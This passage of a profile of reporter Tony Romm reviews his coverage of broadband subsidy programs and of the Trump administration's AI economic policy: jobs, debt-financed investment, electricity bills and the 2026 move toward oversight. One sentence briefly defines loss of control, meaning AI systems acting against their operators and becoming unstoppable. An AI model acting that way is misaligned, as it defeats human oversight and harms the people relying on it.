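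Under the second program, the complaints shifted to aggressive selling. Some people said that Assurance Wireless, owned by T-Mobile, had signed them up without their knowledge or moved their discount from another provider, leaving them with a bill from that provider. T-Mobile replied that there was "no instance" in which this could happen without the customer's permission. This was the most direct denial in the story. It was impossible to tell from the complaints alone who was right, because the FCC had removed the complainants' names and other details.

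Soon afterwards Representative Frank Pallone, who chaired the House committee responsible for telecommunications, wrote to 13 companies asking about their prices, marketing and sales commissions. The Washington Post's *Congress probes telecom giants’ tactics in U.S. internet aid program* reported that he also acknowledged that "many issues have been resolved".

The Affordable Connectivity Program, which at one time helped more than 23 million households, ended on 1 June 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Broadband Breakfast's *One Year Without the Affordable Connectivity Program* reported that the program's $14.2 billion was nearly gone by the end of 2023 and that several attempts in Congress to extend it failed, including a $7 billion bill.

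By then Romm was in the accountability job, following laws he had covered as they passed through Congress. In April 2024 The Post reported on another part of the infrastructure law, a $42.5 billion program to build internet networks. Some states wanted companies that took the money to charge their poorest customers less. AT&T, Charter, Comcast and Verizon called the proposed price cuts illegal and lobbied against them state by state, according to the Benton Institute's summary. Regulators in California, New York, Virginia and elsewhere were rethinking, weakening or dropping their plans, two months before the federal discount on monthly bills ended.

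## What has he reported about artificial intelligence and the economy?

At The New York Times, Romm has treated artificial intelligence as one part of President Trump's economic policy. His fullest article on it, *Chasing an Economic Boom, White House Dismisses Risks of A.I.*, came out on 24 December 2025. He wrote it with Colby Smith, who covers the Federal Reserve for the paper. Seven months earlier, they had written a similar article about Trump pressing ahead with tariffs and tax cuts despite warnings from economists and investors about the costs.

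### Tariffs and tax cuts

On 22 May 2025 House Republicans passed a large package of tax cuts, and the next day Trump threatened a 50% tariff on the European Union and a 25% tariff on Apple. In *Ignoring warning signs, Trump presses his economic agenda*, Romm and Smith (2025) reported that investors were demanding much more to lend to the US government because they expected more debt, higher inflation and slower growth.

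The White House had projected that the tax cuts could raise output by as much as 5.2% in the short term. Outside economists thought the package could add well over $3 trillion to the national debt. It mostly extended tax cuts from 2017, so few people would see their after-tax income rise. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a nonpartisan research group, estimated that many of the lowest earners would be about $1,300 worse off on average in 2030, after counting cuts to safety-net programs.

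Stephen Miran, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, replied that "folks have cried wolf a lot". Romm and Smith also acknowledged that layoffs were low, that unemployment was stable and that economists did not expect a full recession. Some judgments in the article are the reporters' own. For example, they wrote that Trump would have to prove investors wrong for many of his policies to work. They also called his approach "sclerotic", which is an odd word to use when businesses were complaining that his policies kept changing.

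Romm kept comparing the president's claims with the data. He and Ben Casselman covered a run of poor hiring figures in an article republished by The Nightly, an Australian news site. *Second weak jobs report in the US undercuts Donald Trump's claim* said the figures confirmed what Trump had been trying to avoid. Growth held up better, and on 23 December 2025 the government reported that the economy had grown at an annual rate of more than 4% in the third quarter. The article on AI appeared the next day.

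### The case for worrying, and the White House's answer

Romm and Smith wrote that the administration had given AI companies money and regulatory support because it wanted more growth from one of the few strong parts of "an otherwise precarious U.S. economy". They wrote that for Trump, AI carried "no risk, only reward". AlterNet's *Trump admin moving ahead with economic agenda despite dire warnings* quotes both passages. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had already described Trump as betting his presidency on AI while playing down its dangers. Romm and Smith concentrated on two economic risks, job losses and a financial bubble, and included the administration's answers to both.

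Their evidence on jobs was about hiring. About 25% of respondents to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey planned to hire less. The article also cited the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who had found that workers aged 22 to 25 were losing ground in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both findings are consistent with the reporters' statement, which AlterNet also quotes, that the data showed "no mass firings because of AI". A company can stop recruiting graduates without dismissing anyone, so people looking for a first job would suffer first. But plans to hire less can change, and it is hard to separate AI from other reasons for hiring fewer young people.

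Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, thought AI would assist workers. He could be right about experienced staff even if Brynjolfsson is right about beginners, because a company whose senior employees get more done with AI may need fewer junior ones.

The main evidence for a bubble was that large technology companies had issued more than $121 billion of debt. If a company's data centers turn out to be worth little, the loss falls mostly on its shareholders when it paid for them out of profits, but if it borrowed the money, its lenders can lose too and may then lend less to other borrowers.

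Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, told the reporters that AI was "too big to fail". He said nobody could know in advance whether AI was a bubble, but that there were "many warning signs". AlterNet summarized his view as a warning that a major crisis in the industry could well lead to a federal bailout. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had ruled out a bailout.

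An administration official also argued that regulation would raise the risk of a bubble. The argument has some merit, since investors have paid for rapid growth, and rules that slowed it could leave companies without enough revenue to repay their debts. But if new rules could bring the investment down, then it is fragile, and disappointing sales could have the same effect.

Others who expressed doubts in the article included Glenn Hubbard, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under George W. Bush, and Bharat Ramamurti, an economic adviser in the Biden White House.

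The headline's word "dismisses" was fair to Trump. In May 2026, according to The New Republic, a reporter asked him about families who feared that AI would take their children's jobs, and he interrupted to say that more people were working than ever before. That didn't answer the question, which was about the future. The magazine called his claim false because the unemployment rate had been lower in 1953, but this is a weak rebuttal, since a growing country can have a record number of people in work without a record low unemployment rate.

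In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* compared AI to the Industrial Revolution but acknowledged that some AI investments would fail and that there could be short-term volatility.

Romm and Smith did not discuss loss of control, the possibility that advanced AI systems will act against the wishes of the people running them and that no one running them will be able to stop them. As economics reporters, they had reason to focus on jobs and debt, but their article does not cover everything the White House was accused of ignoring.

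### Electricity bills

In mid-January 2026, Romm reported in *Trump and States Aim to Stop A.I. From Inflating Energy Bills* that demand from data centers had driven up electricity bills and frustrated consumers, a problem the White House did not dismiss. Anger about bills had already helped Democrats to major wins in Virginia and New Jersey in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

The story almost certainly concerned a plan the administration announced on 16 January with the governors of all 13 states served by PJM Interconnection, the country's largest grid operator. They wanted PJM to hold an emergency auction in which technology companies would bid for long-term electricity contracts. Developers could then build power plants with a buyer already secured, and technology companies, rather than households, would in effect pay for the plants. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration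 Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026) put the value of the new plants at more than $15 billion.

Bloomberg's *Trump Pushes for Emergency Power Auction to Support AI Boom* (2026) called the plan non-binding, and PBS News reported that a White House spokeswoman later complained that PJM had failed to carry it out. Still, within a month of the December article, the administration was publicly trying to limit one of the industry's costs to consumers, so "no risk, only reward" seems too sweeping a description of its policy. However, voters could already see their electricity bills, while most had not yet seen any effect on jobs.

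### Jobs and prices in 2026

The December article's caution about jobs has held up well. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by four economists on the Federal Reserve's staff, reviewed the evidence and found small, somewhat mixed effects on the labor market and little effect on productivity so far. The economists did most of the analysis by June 2026. In September, the economist Paul Krugman, a critic of Trump's AI policy, wrote in *Why Is Trump Still Boosting AI?* (2026) that he still saw little evidence of either massive job losses or soaring productivity.

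Hassett went further, saying on 11 May that there was "no sign in the current data" of anyone losing a job because of AI, according to Lee (2026) in *White House Says AI Has Not Yet Taken Jobs*. That claim was too strong, because employers had blamed AI for 54,836 planned layoffs in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Those layoffs were less than 5% of the roughly 1.2 million job cuts announced that year, and employers may have made some of them even without AI, since technology companies were also shedding workers they had hired during the pandemic. Hassett also said that a government task force was studying AI's possible effect on employment, so the White House was taking the question more seriously than Trump's remarks suggested.

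Federal Reserve officials have since described a problem much like the one Romm and Smith reported in May 2025, when tariffs threatened to raise prices and slow growth together. The Fed normally fights unemployment by cutting interest rates, which encourages people and companies to spend. Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom the December article quoted, warned in a February 2026 speech that if AI has made certain skills unnecessary, more spending may not bring back the jobs that relied on them and could push up prices, according to Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026).

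By June, Cook was pointing to signs that AI investment was already raising prices for chips, software and construction labor. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said companies told her they had not yet seen the productivity gains. Both remarks appear in Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). The paper by Carollo and colleagues also found higher prices for things data centers need, such as memory chips. The December article gave more attention to jobs and the bubble, but inflation is now the cost with the clearest evidence.

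The timing also matters for the federal debt, because the administration was counting on growth to make its tax cuts affordable, and AI is the most obvious source of that growth. Ernie Tedeschi, an economist at the payments company Stripe, calculated that even growth above 3% a year for a decade would only stabilize the debt. "We should absolutely not be planning for the optimistic scenario," he told PBS News.

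### The fall in AI shares

The bubble warning looks stronger than it did in December 2025. Shares in companies tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about how companies were financing AI and whether the spending would pay off.

The crisis West had in mind would probably involve large companies unable to pay their debts, rather than a fall in share prices. If one came, Sacks's promise might carry little weight. He had left his post by May 2026, when Fortune's *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (2026) quoted him as saying that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". A government that believed this would find it very hard to let the industry's biggest companies fail.

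### The turn towards oversight

White House policy has changed most on the dangers of AI models, a subject the December article largely left out. On 4 May 2026 The Times reported that Trump, after a hands-off first year, was considering government oversight of new models. According to the passage quoted by Goddard (2026) in *White House Considers Vetting AI Models*, officials were discussing an executive order to set up a working group with technology executives, and one possibility was a formal government review of new models. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that by September senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible safeguards.

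Trump did not follow a steady course. Krugman wrote that, in the same month, Trump was calling concerns about AI's dangers a "hoax" and opposing any regulation. *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI* (Huo, 2026) reports that he met AI executives at the White House on 29 September and promoted a new government AI tool. Romm and Smith's description of an enthusiastic president therefore still fit nine months later, even though his staff were working on restrictions.

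It is less clear who now runs the policy. Staff at the government's AI safety center, which is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, had begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) in November. Susie Wiles coordinated AI policy for eight months as White House chief of staff but has since left that job. The Information's undated *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* described the administration as trying to fill the gap.

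### What he has said himself

Romm has said little about AI in his own voice. In a February 2026 post, he praised a Times investigation he did not write into the economic danger of American dependence on chips made in Taiwan. It found that technology executives had treated the danger as an afterthought while competing for profits. A confidential 2022 report for the US chip industry estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American economic output by 11%, twice the drop in the 2008 recession, according to the account reposted by World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*.

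The post shows that he thought the investigation was important, but it does not establish whether he agrees with the 11% estimate or shares the worries about jobs and a bubble that he reported in December.
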